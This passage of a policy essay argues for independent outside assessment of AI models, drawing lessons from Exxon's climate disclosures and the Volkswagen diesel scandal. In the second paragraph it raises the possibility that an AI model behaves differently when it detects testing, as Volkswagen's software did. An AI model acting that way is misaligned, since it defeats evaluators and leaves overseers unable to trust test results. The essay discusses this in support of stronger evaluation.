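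If Exxon had been required to publish its 1982 briefing, reporters could have quoted it against every advertisement that called the science unsettled, and ExxonMobil might have stopped running those advertisements years earlier. But disclosure wouldn't have ended the arguments about cost, because they didn't depend on hiding anything. Bommasani and colleagues praise the Stern Review of 2006, in which the British economist Nicholas Stern estimated that climate change could cost 5 to 20% of the world's output a year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. The cap-and-trade bill still failed in the Senate less than four years later.

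The case for outside assessment is stronger for AI than for oil, because outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than Exxon, because an AI model might also behave differently when tested. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the open road, using cars they could obtain without Volkswagen's permission.

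California adopted part of the report's advice in September 2025, in a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but not to hire independent auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Those evaluators will need the right to publish their findings without the company's consent. The American Petroleum Institute also hired outside scientists, and it was free to ignore their 1968 warning.
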